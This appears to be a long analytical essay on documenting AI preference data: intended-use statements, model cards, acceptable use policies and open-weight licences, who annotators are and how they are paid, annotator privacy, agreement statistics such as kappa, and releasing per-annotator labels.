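A general-purpose chat model poses a more basic problem, because Mitchell and colleagues let developers define the intended use as broadly as they like. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a proposal for official registers of AI models, suggests that even "This model generates strings of text based on prompts" would be worth recording. That description might help a regulator sort text models from image models, but it wouldn't help a hospital choosing between chat models, because it is true of all of them.

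Critics can fairly call a statement of intended use empty if it covers almost anything and gives no reason to expect the model to succeed at any particular task. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) lists incomplete definition of use as a risk in itself, since the relevant dangers depend on where and how people use the model. The developer may not be evading the question, though, because it often has no idea what its customers will do.

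A broad claim can still be meaningful if the developer is willing to defend it. In August 2024, the Allen Institute for AI invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to find flaws in its open model OLMo. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers wrote a deliberately unachievable model card, which claimed that OLMo supported all common uses of language models, and paid for evidence that the model fell short of this claim. The 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 in total.

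One participant with a background in policy research noticed that "all common uses" could include legal advice. OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The institute changed the card to rule out this use. Another of its documents already did so, but the participants had not seen it.

McGregor and colleagues use the episode to compare two ways of describing scope. With a denylist, the developer permits everything except the uses it has found unsafe. With an allowlist, it names the permitted uses and excludes everything else. Current documentation mostly uses denylists. If medical advice is missing from a denylist, the hospital can't tell whether the developer tested it thoroughly or never thought of it. An allowlist that omitted medical advice would clearly exclude it, but would also exclude many harmless uses that the developer did not anticipate. McGregor and colleagues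 expect a combination of the two to work best.

A developer that cannot list every use of a model can still list what it tested, and I think this is the best answer to the charge that intended-use statements are empty. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) accepts that the full limits of a general-purpose model are very difficult to work out, but still recommends describing broad categories of foreseeable use, misuse and abuse, and documenting what the developer knows about the model's limits. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a template with a field for anything "not evaluated or insufficiently tested". Its tick boxes include safety across languages, use with external tools, and risks in a named domain.

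The invented company could fill in this field in a few minutes. All its preference pairs are in English, and it has run no tests with patients. It might add that it has never tested the model with children. The company can't list every untested use, so it should choose the ones readers are most likely to try. For a general-purpose model, this list will usually help readers more than another paragraph on intended uses.

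### Cards, use policies and licences

A model card informs its readers, an acceptable use policy sets norms for them, and a licence may bind them legally, but none of the three stops anyone from using a model. Chae and colleagues argue that treating them all as "transparency" hides these differences.

Klyman (2024) explains in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences and terms of service generally don't refer to them. Listing a use as out of scope in a model card is therefore weaker than prohibiting it in an acceptable use policy that is part of a licence or terms of service. Klyman collected such policies from 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. Prohibited uses differ between developers, so a hospital cannot assume that one developer's restrictions match another's. Twenty-six of the policies explicitly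 prohibited misinformation or disinformation, but only eight mentioned medical advice.

Besides an acceptable use policy, which limits what people may ask for, a developer may have a model behaviour policy, which determines how the model responds. Preference training is one way to put a model behaviour policy into effect. According to Klyman, Meta described the risks that RLHF was meant to reduce in Llama 2, including unqualified medical, legal and financial advice, in terms that match the model's use policy.

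Makers of preference data therefore have a reason to document the policies behind their labels. If the invented company told its contractors to prefer refusals whenever its use policy prohibited a request, another developer who trains on the pairs may reproduce those refusals without having seen the policy.

### Whether Apache 2.0 leaves room for restrictions

Many developers release open-weight models under Apache 2.0, a software licence that lets people copy, modify, redistribute and sell the licensed work. Chae and colleagues argue that a developer cannot coherently combine this licence with a list of forbidden uses.

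They concede that Apache 2.0 does not expressly prohibit such restrictions, but argue that it grants broad rights unconditionally, does not require users to accept further terms, and lists every condition for redistribution. A developer who adds "but not for medical advice" is therefore trying to take back rights the licence has already granted. Switching to MIT or another licence approved by the Open Source Initiative would not help, because the Initiative does not approve licences that discriminate between fields of activity.

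Publishing the restrictions separately can also make them harder to enforce. An open-source licence grants permission without needing the user's agreement, but a separate use policy needs agreement, or at least proper notice. Chae and colleagues point out that US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. A policy that the model card never mentions is in an even weaker position.

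They propose a revised Apache licence for models that attaches the use policy and replaces the copyright notice with the model card. A custom licence may not bind people either. Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights and outputs are largely not copyrightable, so it is unclear whether the developer has anything to license. Contract law may not make the restrictions enforceable, because some US courts refuse to enforce contract terms that forbid copying what copyright does not protect. Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If someone publishes a restricted model's outputs as preference data, a developer who trains on them may never have accepted any terms.

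As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sought damages or a court order to enforce its restrictions on use, although some had suspended accounts. Image generators were obvious test cases because almost all their licences prohibited making intimate images of people without consent, and users made them anyway. San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a developer, eventually sued the operators of websites that misused open models in this way.

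Chae and colleagues accept that weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright and that developers can rarely monitor what people do with downloaded models. But they argue that use policies can work without lawsuits. Hosting platforms could require users to acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, collect reports of misuse, and remove models repeatedly linked to it. These measures seem more promising than the revised licence, though a platform cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

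It is also debatable whether developers should have more power to enforce their own rules. Henderson and Lemley think legislation should separate good uses from bad ones, because private restrictions can discourage honest research and protect companies from competition. So even if the objection that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for use restrictions is correct, it may be a poor reason to abandon the licence.

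### Llama 4 and Gemma 4

Meta's licence for Llama 4, its 2025 open-weight model family, includes an acceptable use policy, and violating it can end the user's permission to use the model. Google released Gemma 4, also open-weight, in 2026 under Apache 2.0, which does not restrict what the model is used for.

Google's earlier approach was closer to Meta's. Its *Gemma Terms of Use* prohibit the uses listed in a separate policy and make that policy part of the agreement. *Google launches truly open source Gemma 4*, a trade press report, presents the new licence, Apache 2.0, as a response to long-standing criticism of those terms. Google's announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), emphasises that developers already understand what the licence lets them modify and reuse.

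Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models that covers high-risk uses, but it releases most of the models under Apache 2.0, and Chae and colleagues found no reference to the policy in the model cards or licences. A hospital could therefore read a model's card and licence without learning that the policy exists.

| Release | Licence | Use policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta's community licence | Part of the licence |
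| Gemma under the earlier terms | Google's own terms | Part of the terms |
| Qwen | Mostly Apache 2.0 | Published separately |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence |

Before a hospital built a helpline on Llama 4, its lawyers would need to check the project against Meta's policy. Gemma 4's licence doesn't list prohibited uses, though health and privacy law would still apply. With either model, the hospital's doctors would need to check the quality of the medical advice, because permission to use a model for this purpose is not evidence that its advice is good.

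A custom licence can also restrict commercial use without restricting harmful use. Willison (2026) quotes a clause from the licence for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If a business sells access to the model as a service and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. This requirement depends on the seller's revenue, not on what its customers do with the model.

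## Who the annotators were

Even if the hospital's lawyers approve a helpline built on the invented company's chat model, its doctors still need to know whose judgements the company used to train the model. The company could truthfully describe its 60 contractors as "experienced annotators", but the doctors would learn almost nothing from that about whether to trust the labels on a question about chest pain.

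### What a description should contain

A useful description lets readers work out whose preferences the labels represent and how much those people knew about the subject. For the invented release, it might look like this:

| Fact | Possible entry | What the hospital can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Advertisement on one freelance website | Who never had the chance to apply |
| Screening | English test and 50 trial pairs; 60 of 140 applicants passed | What kind of judge the company wanted |
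| Numbers | 60 people, three of whom supplied half the labels | Whether a few people's tastes dominate |
| Country | 40 in the Philippines, 20 in the US | Which laws and health services they know |
| Language | English is a second language for 45 | Whether they would notice a patronising tone |
| Expertise | No medical training | How much a label on a health question is worth |
| Demographics | Two people over 60 | Whether older people's preferences had much weight |
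| Training | Two-hour practice session | Whether they understood the task in the same way |
| Pay | $18 an hour | Whether they earned more by rushing |

Which demographics to report depends on the task. An annotator's age could affect which advice about retirement or falls they prefer, but it has little effect on their judgment of whether a spreadsheet formula works.

A good description of annotators can be short. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one by Haber and colleagues, who had 15,000 online comments labelled for personal attacks in 2023. Haber and colleagues explain in a few paragraphs that they recruited 14 people through Upwork, then screened and trained them. Twelve were native or near-native Indonesian speakers, but only six had intermediate or better Malay. Readers can reasonably conclude that the labels are more reliable for Indonesian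 comments than for Malay ones.

### When the mix of annotators decides the label

Suppose annotators in group A prefer a response to the alternative 70% of the time and those in group B only 20%. If group A supplies 70% of the labels, the response wins 55% of its comparisons (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20%). If each group supplies half, it wins only 45%. A reward model trained on the first set of labels would score the response above the alternative, and one trained on the second would score it below. The ranking reverses when group A's share of the labels passes 60%.

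Each group's share of the labels is what matters, and it can differ greatly from its share of the annotators. Suppose the invented company hired 30 people from each group, but three fast workers supplied half the labels and the other 57 divided the rest equally.

| The three fast workers | Group A's share of the labels | Comparisons the response wins |
|---|---|---|
| None; everyone works equally | 50% | 45% |
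| All from group A | 74% | 57% |
| All from group B | 26% | 33% |

All three rows describe a perfectly balanced team of 60, so a demographic table that counts only people would be the same for each.

A small share of the annotators often produces much of the data. The *WebGPT* project (2021) hired 56 contractors to help train a model to answer questions using a web browser, and the top five provided around half of the data. Ganguli and colleagues found that about 50 of their roughly 300 red-team workers made about 80% of the attacks, which readers can check using the worker ID numbers in the released transcripts.

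### What CrowdWorkSheets adds

Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, set out 25 questions for developers who use crowdsourced labels. They object to the common practice of treating crowdworkers as interchangeable. A datasheet asks who took part in collecting the data, whereas CrowdWorkSheets also asks why the developer chose those people. Its six questions on selection are, in shortened form:

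1. Should some perspectives count for more, and how did you find people who hold them?
2. Would some perspectives be harmful to include, and how did you screen them out?
3. Did you use demographic characteristics to select annotators?
4. What combined demographic statistics do you have?
5. Could these characteristics have affected the labels?
6. Does the pool include the communities that a model trained on the data may affect?

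Other questions cover the risks to annotators, the choice of platform, how annotators could contact the developer, what they earned, and whether they can withdraw their data.

Díaz and colleagues illustrate the questions with an imaginary dataset of 20,000 tweets rated for toxicity. Its developers favour annotators who have experienced online harassment and require at least 10% of annotators to be over 65. They also reject anyone who fails to label several plainly toxic tweets as toxic. By design, the annotators don't represent the public. A reader who knows this can use their labels to protect likely targets of abuse without mistaking the labels for average opinion.

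The first question is hard to answer for a medical product, because doctors' expertise is a reason to give them more weight but can also mislead them. Díaz and colleagues cite a study by Aroyo and Welty in which annotators marked the medical relations that a text expressed. Experts were more likely than other people to mark relations that the text did not express, because they already knew them to be true. A doctor judging helpline answers might similarly overlook a missing step that a patient wouldn't know to take. The hospital would probably want both doctors and patients as annotators, and a record of which group judged each answer.

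A company could use CrowdWorkSheets to report two facts about the invented release that fit no specific question in a datasheet: the change of instructions after 12,000 pairs and the 67% agreement between contractors. But none of its 25 questions directly asks how many annotators there were, how they divided the work or how well they knew the language, so a company could answer all of them without revealing that three people supplied half the labels.

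### InstructGPT's 40 contractors

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the selection in unusual detail. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model responses and wrote answers to delicate prompts. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, so it also asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers compared candidates' flags and rankings with their own and looked for roughly 75% agreement.

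This screening means the labels partly reflect the tastes of OpenAI's researchers, since candidates who ranked responses very differently from them were less likely to be hired. A demographic table alone would not show this.

The demographic table is less informative than it seems because only 19 people answered the voluntary survey. The nationality percentages fit 18 answers, so the 17% who were American were three people, alongside four Filipinos and four Bangladeshis. If the whole team numbered 40, anywhere from three to 25 of them could have been American.

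Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their labellers mostly come from the US or Southeast Asia, but only seven of the 18 who gave a nationality were American or Filipino. The conclusion fits the ethnicity figures better, since ten of the 19 labellers (53%) chose "Southeast Asian". The published list has no South Asian category, so some of the Bangladeshis may have chosen the nearest available label. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' documents, cites the 53% as the share of labellers based in Southeast Asia, although the question was about ethnicity, not residence. Reporting nationality, country of residence and ethnicity separately, each with the number of people who answered, would prevent most of this confusion.

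OpenAI had published a similar table two years earlier in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), with survey results from 21 labellers, who were more likely to be White and American. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI's reports on GPT-4 and later models add nothing about the people who supplied preferences.

### Later and larger pools

Anthropic chose the annotators for HH-RLHF differently. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), the researchers began with US MTurk workers who held the "master" qualification. About 20 of these workers had supplied roughly 80% of the data, and the researchers evaluated them mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and did not filter workers by agreement with one another or with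 Anthropic. They later also hired people on Upwork, but MTurk workers still account for about 80% of the datasets.

A reader can infer that the labels largely reflect the preferences of a small group of Americans who write well. It is unclear whether those people could recognise a factual error such as a wrong dose. Bai and colleagues did not expect the annotators to check facts carefully, and note that they often preferred responses with broken web links. The researchers also tried MTurk's international workforce and found the quality considerably lower, but they based this on spot checks, not a systematic study. That is weak evidence for excluding annotators from other countries, especially since people around the world now use the dataset.

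The two parts of the HH-RLHF repository also need separate descriptions because their annotators differed. Chalkidis reports that 68% of the annotators for the preference study were White. Ganguli and colleagues report that 79% of the workers who produced the red-team transcripts were White, and that 66% of those workers had a college degree, compared with 33% in the US census data they used.

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links the judgements of 1,500 participants from 75 countries to their backgrounds. A developer can therefore compare groups on a particular subject, or give an under-represented group more weight, instead of guessing from a summary table. Small groups are still a problem, because a handful of participants can't represent a country.

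For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, a Google-led team collected and released about 23,000 judgements from 550 raters on what someone facing a dilemma should do (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives the number of ratings from each nationality, age group and gender, which is more useful than a count of raters because it shows how much of the work each group did. About 93% of the ratings came from people listed under the US or England. The ethics statement describes the pay as fair and in line with market rates but gives no amount.

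### From pay per task to pay per hour

Readers need to know how long a task takes to judge a payment per task. Ganguli and colleagues paid MTurk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five red-team conversations, and found that people could finish at least two sets an hour, which works out to at least $15 to $19 an hour. They paid Upwork contractors $20 an hour.

This conversion counts only the time spent on the task. Díaz and colleagues cite a report that crowdworkers do 18 minutes of unpaid work, such as searching for tasks, for every paid hour. At that rate, $15 pays for 78 minutes, or about $11.54 an hour. Someone with a steady supply of tasks from one developer would lose less time to unpaid work.

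The same conversion can show when an estimate is optimistic. *Nano* (2022), a study of steering a language model with human feedback, paid $0.02 per label and estimated this at $9.60 an hour. To earn that, a worker would have to produce one label every 7.5 seconds. At 15 seconds per label, the wage would be $4.80 an hour.

The speed of the developer's software also affects how much annotators earn for their time. Anthropic's crowdworkers pointed out that some of its models took longer to respond, and Bai and colleagues raised the payment to compensate. A good datasheet entry would therefore state the payment, the typical time per task, and whether the developer paid for training and rejected work.

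How annotators were paid is relevant to fairness, and knowing it also helps readers judge the labels, because people paid per task earn more by hurrying. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, although MTurk workers produced data much faster.

### How much background affects judgements

The 50-point gap between groups A and B was invented, and real gaps may be much smaller. They probably depend on the subject.

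Annotators' backgrounds affect some judgements about social matters. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite Pei and Jurgens (2023), who found that demographic characteristics influence what people consider offensive, and Jiang and colleagues (2024), who found that social and political attitudes affect judgements of sexism. Demographic categories can also miss relevant experience. Díaz and colleagues describe a study of Twitter images posted by young people involved with gangs in Chicago. Local people with ties to the community interpreted the images quite differently from graduate students in social work, even though the students had received training for the task.

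Taubenfeld and colleagues found much less variation. Ten raters read each of 2,262 scenarios and chose between two actions, one of which displayed more of a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness. In one scenario, someone has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland without having checked their savings or work schedule. Every rater who judged it recommended waiting.

Across all the scenarios, men and women differed by no more than two percentage points on any of the four traits. Excluding tiny groups, the largest gap for any characteristic was six points. Raters aged 18 to 34 chose the more empathetic action 47% of the time, and those aged 45 to 54 chose it 41% of the time. With a six-point gap, changing the pool from 70/30 to 50/50 would move the overall result by only 1.2 points, compared with ten points in the invented example. That shift would change the winner only if opinion was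 almost evenly divided.

Taubenfeld and colleagues reasonably describe their results as consistent across the groups they observed, but this doesn't show that background is unimportant. The raters were overwhelmingly American or British, and the comparison includes no test of statistical significance. Averages can also hide opposite preferences. Suppose younger raters choose the empathetic action 80% of the time when a friend needs money and 40% of the time when a parent needs care, and older raters do the reverse. Both groups average 60% but disagree strongly about both scenarios. Preference training uses individual comparisons, so such disagreement could affect a model even when the averages match.

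In OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, then repeatedly trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The model predicted the preferences of new labellers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers it had been trained on. This small drop suggests that the model had learned more than the quirks of individual labellers. But all the labellers had passed the same screening, so the experiment can't show how well the model would predict the preferences of nurses or elderly patients.

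The hospital should therefore worry less about the contractors' ages when using the model to book appointments than when using it to advise people on end-of-life care. The company can't foresee every use, so it should publish enough about the contractors for users to make that judgement themselves.

### What researchers report about their annotators

Kunilovskaya and colleagues carried out the largest check of such descriptions, covering papers published in leading natural language processing (NLP) venues between 2018 and 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation", and ended up with 1,603 papers containing 2,667 annotation tasks. They counted tasks separately because one paper might use experts to build a dataset and students to rate a model's output.

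Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read the papers and recorded what each one reported. To test this method, 12 people coded 72 tasks from 41 other papers and resolved their disagreements. The model matched their final answers 79.9% of the time, while pairs of people working independently matched each other 79.2%. The method is accurate enough for broad patterns but not for criticising individual papers, which Kunilovskaya and colleagues also advise against.

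Researchers usually reported how they recruited annotators (90.4% of tasks) and how many items those people labelled (86.0%). They rarely reported training (18.7%) or language proficiency (24.0%). These shares of tasks with each fact reported, before and after 2022, come from the study's detailed counts:

| Fact about the annotators | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% |
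| Items per annotator | 16.4% | 25.2% |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Whether they were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Exact payment | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The study also gives a figure of 86.5% for expertise, which makes the field look better than it is because it includes tasks that needed no special knowledge, about 40% of the total. Researchers described their annotators' level of expertise in only about 47% of tasks. Reporting of education apparently rose from 22% to 47%, but under the coding rules, education counted as reported whenever a paper called its annotators experts.

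In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data, annotation and ethics. Reporting improved on every line of the table, but it had already been improving before 2022, so we can't tell from a simple comparison of the two periods whether the checklist helped.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues therefore compared the later results with the earlier trend. They scored each task by dividing the number of facts reported by the number that applied to it. Age and gender, for instance, counted only for subjective topics such as hate speech. They then fitted a statistical model that allowed for a sudden jump in 2022 and a different rate of improvement afterwards. The jump was modest, and they found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate improvement. Scores kept rising after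 2022, but more slowly than before.

Reporting may have slowed because the checklist formalised habits that were already spreading. It was based on one that NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had introduced in 2021. The slowdown may also reflect a change in the kind of work being done, since researchers began running many more evaluations of model output after 2022 and document these less thoroughly than new datasets. But scores levelled off for both kinds of task at about the same time, so this shift can't fully explain the slowdown. Differences between the three largest conferences also shrank, which may mean that the checklist helped the weaker ones catch up. There is no comparable group of conferences without a checklist, so nobody can tell whether reporting would have stalled sooner without one.

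Authors can also answer a checklist without giving the information it asks for. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) answers a question about its annotators' demographics by stating that the researchers did not collect any. It then gives figures from a 2018 study for MTurk as a whole, including that 75% of its workers are in the US and 16% in India. Readers can't tell whether any of the paper's own annotators lived in India.

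The findings are only indirect evidence about alignment releases. Only about 13% of the tasks asked people to compare or rank items, as preference annotation does, and the main reporting rates combine all kinds of task. The search terms may also favour papers that emphasise their annotation, so reporting across the whole field could be worse. Some researchers may also have trained or paid their annotators without reporting it.

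### Privacy

Some of these facts could expose the annotators. In an otherwise excellent description, Haber and colleagues report that one annotator identified as being from Flores and another as from Sumatra. InstructGPT's table includes one Albanian and one Zimbabwean. If a dataset attached nationality to every label, anyone who knew that the Zimbabwean contractor had worked for OpenAI could look up that person's judgements on politics or sex.

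Combining details makes annotators much easier to identify. Suppose the invented company labels every record with one of four age bands, three gender categories and five countries. That makes 60 combinations for 60 contractors, so many of them would be the only person with their combination, and removing their names would do little to protect them. Surveys may also cover sensitive traits. Chalkidis reports that 10% of the HH-RLHF annotators identified as LGBTQ+.

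Publishing only combined tables removes most of this danger. The company could also withhold the exact figure for any group smaller than five. It could then report that fewer than five contractors were over 60, rather than that two were, and the hospital would learn nearly as much. With only combined tables, however, outsiders can't recalculate the labels for a different mix of people, as they can with PRISM. The company could partly make up for this by publishing how each group judged the main topics, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did for their four traits.

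Broad categories are also useful if they fit the annotators. "South Asia" makes individuals harder to identify than "Bangladesh" does, and still tells readers something about the annotators' experience. InstructGPT's list had no South Asian option, so it provided neither detail nor a suitable broad category for annotators from the region.

Consent is harder to secure from people who depend on the developer for work. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* made its survey of labellers optional and anonymous, and assured them that the results would not affect hiring or firing. Ganguli and colleagues let workers answer "prefer not to say" to any question. Such protections can make the statistics less accurate. *LaMDA* (2022), a study of Google's dialogue models, removed identifying details from its survey of volunteers and consequently counted some people twice. That seems acceptable if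 the developer explains the error, as Google did.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues want more reporting but warn against collecting sensitive information when it is unnecessary or unsafe. The invented company, for example, has no good reason to ask about religion when its contractors are comparing office emails. Privacy is a much weaker reason for omitting how many annotators there were, how they shared the work or what training they received. Researchers did not report training for about 81% of the tasks in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' study, though a sentence about a two-hour practice session would identify nobody.

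## How human judgements became labels

Besides a description of the invented company's 60 contractors, readers need to know what the contractors saw, what the company asked them to do, and how it turned their answers into labels. The company changed their instructions partway through, from rewarding caution to rewarding thoroughness, and even a perfect description of the contractors would not reveal that change.

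### Prompts, responses and instructions

The source of the prompts affects how hard the choices are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which compared chatbot answers written with and without stored facts about the user, took its prompts from participants' own ChatGPT histories. From each participant's 100 candidate pairs, the researchers kept the 15 that a model ranked highest for large differences based on those facts. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) selected for hard cases instead. The researchers had a model write 62,612 prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful, then chose 150, aiming to take 64% from the middle of the range. Even careful people will disagree more about borderline prompts, so an agreement figure means little without details of where the prompts came from and how they were selected.

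The developer should also name the models that wrote the responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the answer that used their stored facts by 48% to 37% when Claude Opus 5 wrote both answers, but preferred the one without stored facts by 60% to 31% when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them. Participants also preferred the personalised answer more often when the researchers had told the model to use stored facts sparingly (43%) than when they had told it to use them wherever possible (35%).

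A release should include the full instructions given to annotators, with the date of each version. Lambert describes such instructions as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, and mentions OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT as a popular public example. Developers who buy data from a vendor should settle publication rights before signing, because the default contract often prohibits releasing the data openly.

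The instructions should also state which objective takes priority when two conflict. Suppose someone asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous. One answer gives the amount and the warning signs, and the other gives only a poison helpline number. A contractor who puts helpfulness first will probably choose the first answer, and one who puts harmlessness first may choose the second. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Pooling the two sets of labels would mix judgements made under different priorities.

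A screenshot can show most of the interface, including the rating scale and any option to skip. The developer should also say whether it randomised the order of the responses and whether the judge also wrote the prompt. Lambert raises the concern that people who judge answers to their own questions may reward flattery.

### Ties, votes and discarded pairs

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 retained judgements (18%) were ties. Without a tie option, these would have been recorded as preferences and been indistinguishable from real ones. A developer should therefore report whether annotators could declare a tie, how often they did, and what it did with those pairs.

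If only one annotator judged each pair, the data contains no direct evidence of disagreement. If several did, the developer needs a rule for combining their answers, such as a majority vote or adjudication, where another person settles disputes. The release should state how many annotators judged each pair, who adjudicated, and how many labels the adjudicator changed. An adjudicator who often overrules the annotators strongly influences the dataset and deserves a description too.

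Filtering out disagreements can make annotators seem to agree more than they did. The invented company's contractors agreed on 67% of the 2,000 pairs that two of them judged. If the company discarded the rest, it could publish 1,340 pairs with 100% agreement. Something similar happened with HelpSteer2, where three to five people judged each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original public version had about 10,000 pairs and left out those with high disagreement, while the full collection had about 12,000.

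A reasonable filter can still change what a test result means. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its reward model predicted 72.8% of preferences correctly. The researchers kept only 291 clear preferences out of 821 judgements for this experiment, so the result doesn't show how well the model handles close calls. Developers should also record discarded batches. Lambert notes that buyers expect to throw out more of a vendor's early deliveries, while the two sides are still working out what they want.

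### What an agreement figure means

Two annotators who pick answers at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two annotators agree on 70% of binary items and would agree on 50% by chance. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, so they achieved 40% of the possible improvement over chance. With the same chance agreement, the invented company's 67% gives a kappa of 0.34.

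The correction depends on the available answers and how often annotators used each one. If they could also declare a tie and used all three options equally, chance agreement would be 33%, and the same 70% would give a kappa of 0.55. Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly every answer is the same. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs in a quality check and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was zero. Publishing the raw percentage, kappa and the frequency of each answer would prevent most misunderstandings.

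Weighted kappa treats a disagreement between "A much better" and "B much better" as worse than one between "A much better" and "A slightly better". *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) explains that Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing answers. That makes it a good choice when each annotator judges a different subset of the pairs.

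Reported figures are hard to compare across these measures. Zhang and colleagues give weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. *TaP* (2025) reports that people agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 response pairs with ties allowed. Unlike the kappas, this percentage is not corrected for chance, so the higher number does not necessarily mean better agreement.

Low agreement can mean that people want different things, or that each person is unsure. A developer can separate the two by showing people the same items again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had originally called their choice much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, though the sample is too small to draw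 firm conclusions from that gap.

Suppose everyone has a settled preference and each judgement matches it 80% of the time. People would then repeat their own choices 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and two people with identical preferences would agree with each other at the same rate. The invented company's 67% could therefore come from contractors who all had the same preferences.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again, their ratings never changed by more than one point, yet agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was low, with an alpha of only 0.33. They seem to have applied different standards fairly consistently, so asking them to be more careful would probably not have helped much.

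### How a 60/40 split disappears

Suppose five contractors compare two answers, and three prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% chance of preferring A corresponds to a score gap of log(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.41. If the company publishes only the majority choice, A is labelled "chosen" and the record looks the same as if all five had agreed.

The difference affects training, because a reward model's penalty depends on which votes it receives:

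| Score gap in favour of A | Predicted chance of preferring A | Average penalty, all five votes | Penalty, majority label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.25 | 0.05 |

With all five votes, the penalty is lowest at a gap of 0.41 and rises if the model is more confident. With only the majority label, the penalty keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the reward model towards more certainty than the contractors expressed.

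Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on majority labels and another on every vote. On MultiPref pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice, the first model gave the response it scored higher a 79% chance of winning on average, compared with 67% for the second. Neither model reliably distinguished pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. The researchers got better results from reward models that predict a spread of scores.

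### The case for releasing each annotator's labels

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) describes four levels of detail. A developer can publish:

1. one combined label per item;
2. the distribution of answers, such as three votes to two;
3. each person's answers under an anonymous ID;
4. those answers together with the person's background.

The distribution is enough to recover the 60/40 split, but individual labels are needed to show whether the same two contractors dissented every time, which would suggest a consistent difference in taste or a misunderstood instruction. Individual labels would also show that three of the invented company's contractors supplied half the labels, and let a user give those three less weight. The fourth level supports comparisons between groups but makes people easier to identify, so the third is a sensible default for most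 releases.

*Diverging Preferences* shows what others can do with individual labels. Zhang and colleagues released the separate answers behind the combined labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with help from the datasets' creators and without collecting new judgements. They found that annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, and read samples of these pairs to find out why. More than 75% of the disagreements involved causes such as the length or complexity of the answer or an ambiguous prompt. For example, when one prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server, one response described the server and the other began to act like one.

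The researchers sometimes disagreed about the causes, with kappas of about 0.59, so the shares are approximate, but developers can still act on them. A more specific prompt could resolve the database example, but people will want answers of different lengths whatever the instructions are.

Collecting many votes on each item is expensive. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gathered 25 ratings for each of 750 responses, 18,750 in all. With that many judgements, the invented company could have labelled nearly all of its 20,000 pairs once. As a compromise, it could ask several people to judge a random sample of the pairs and publish all their answers.

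### Whether the labels record stable preferences

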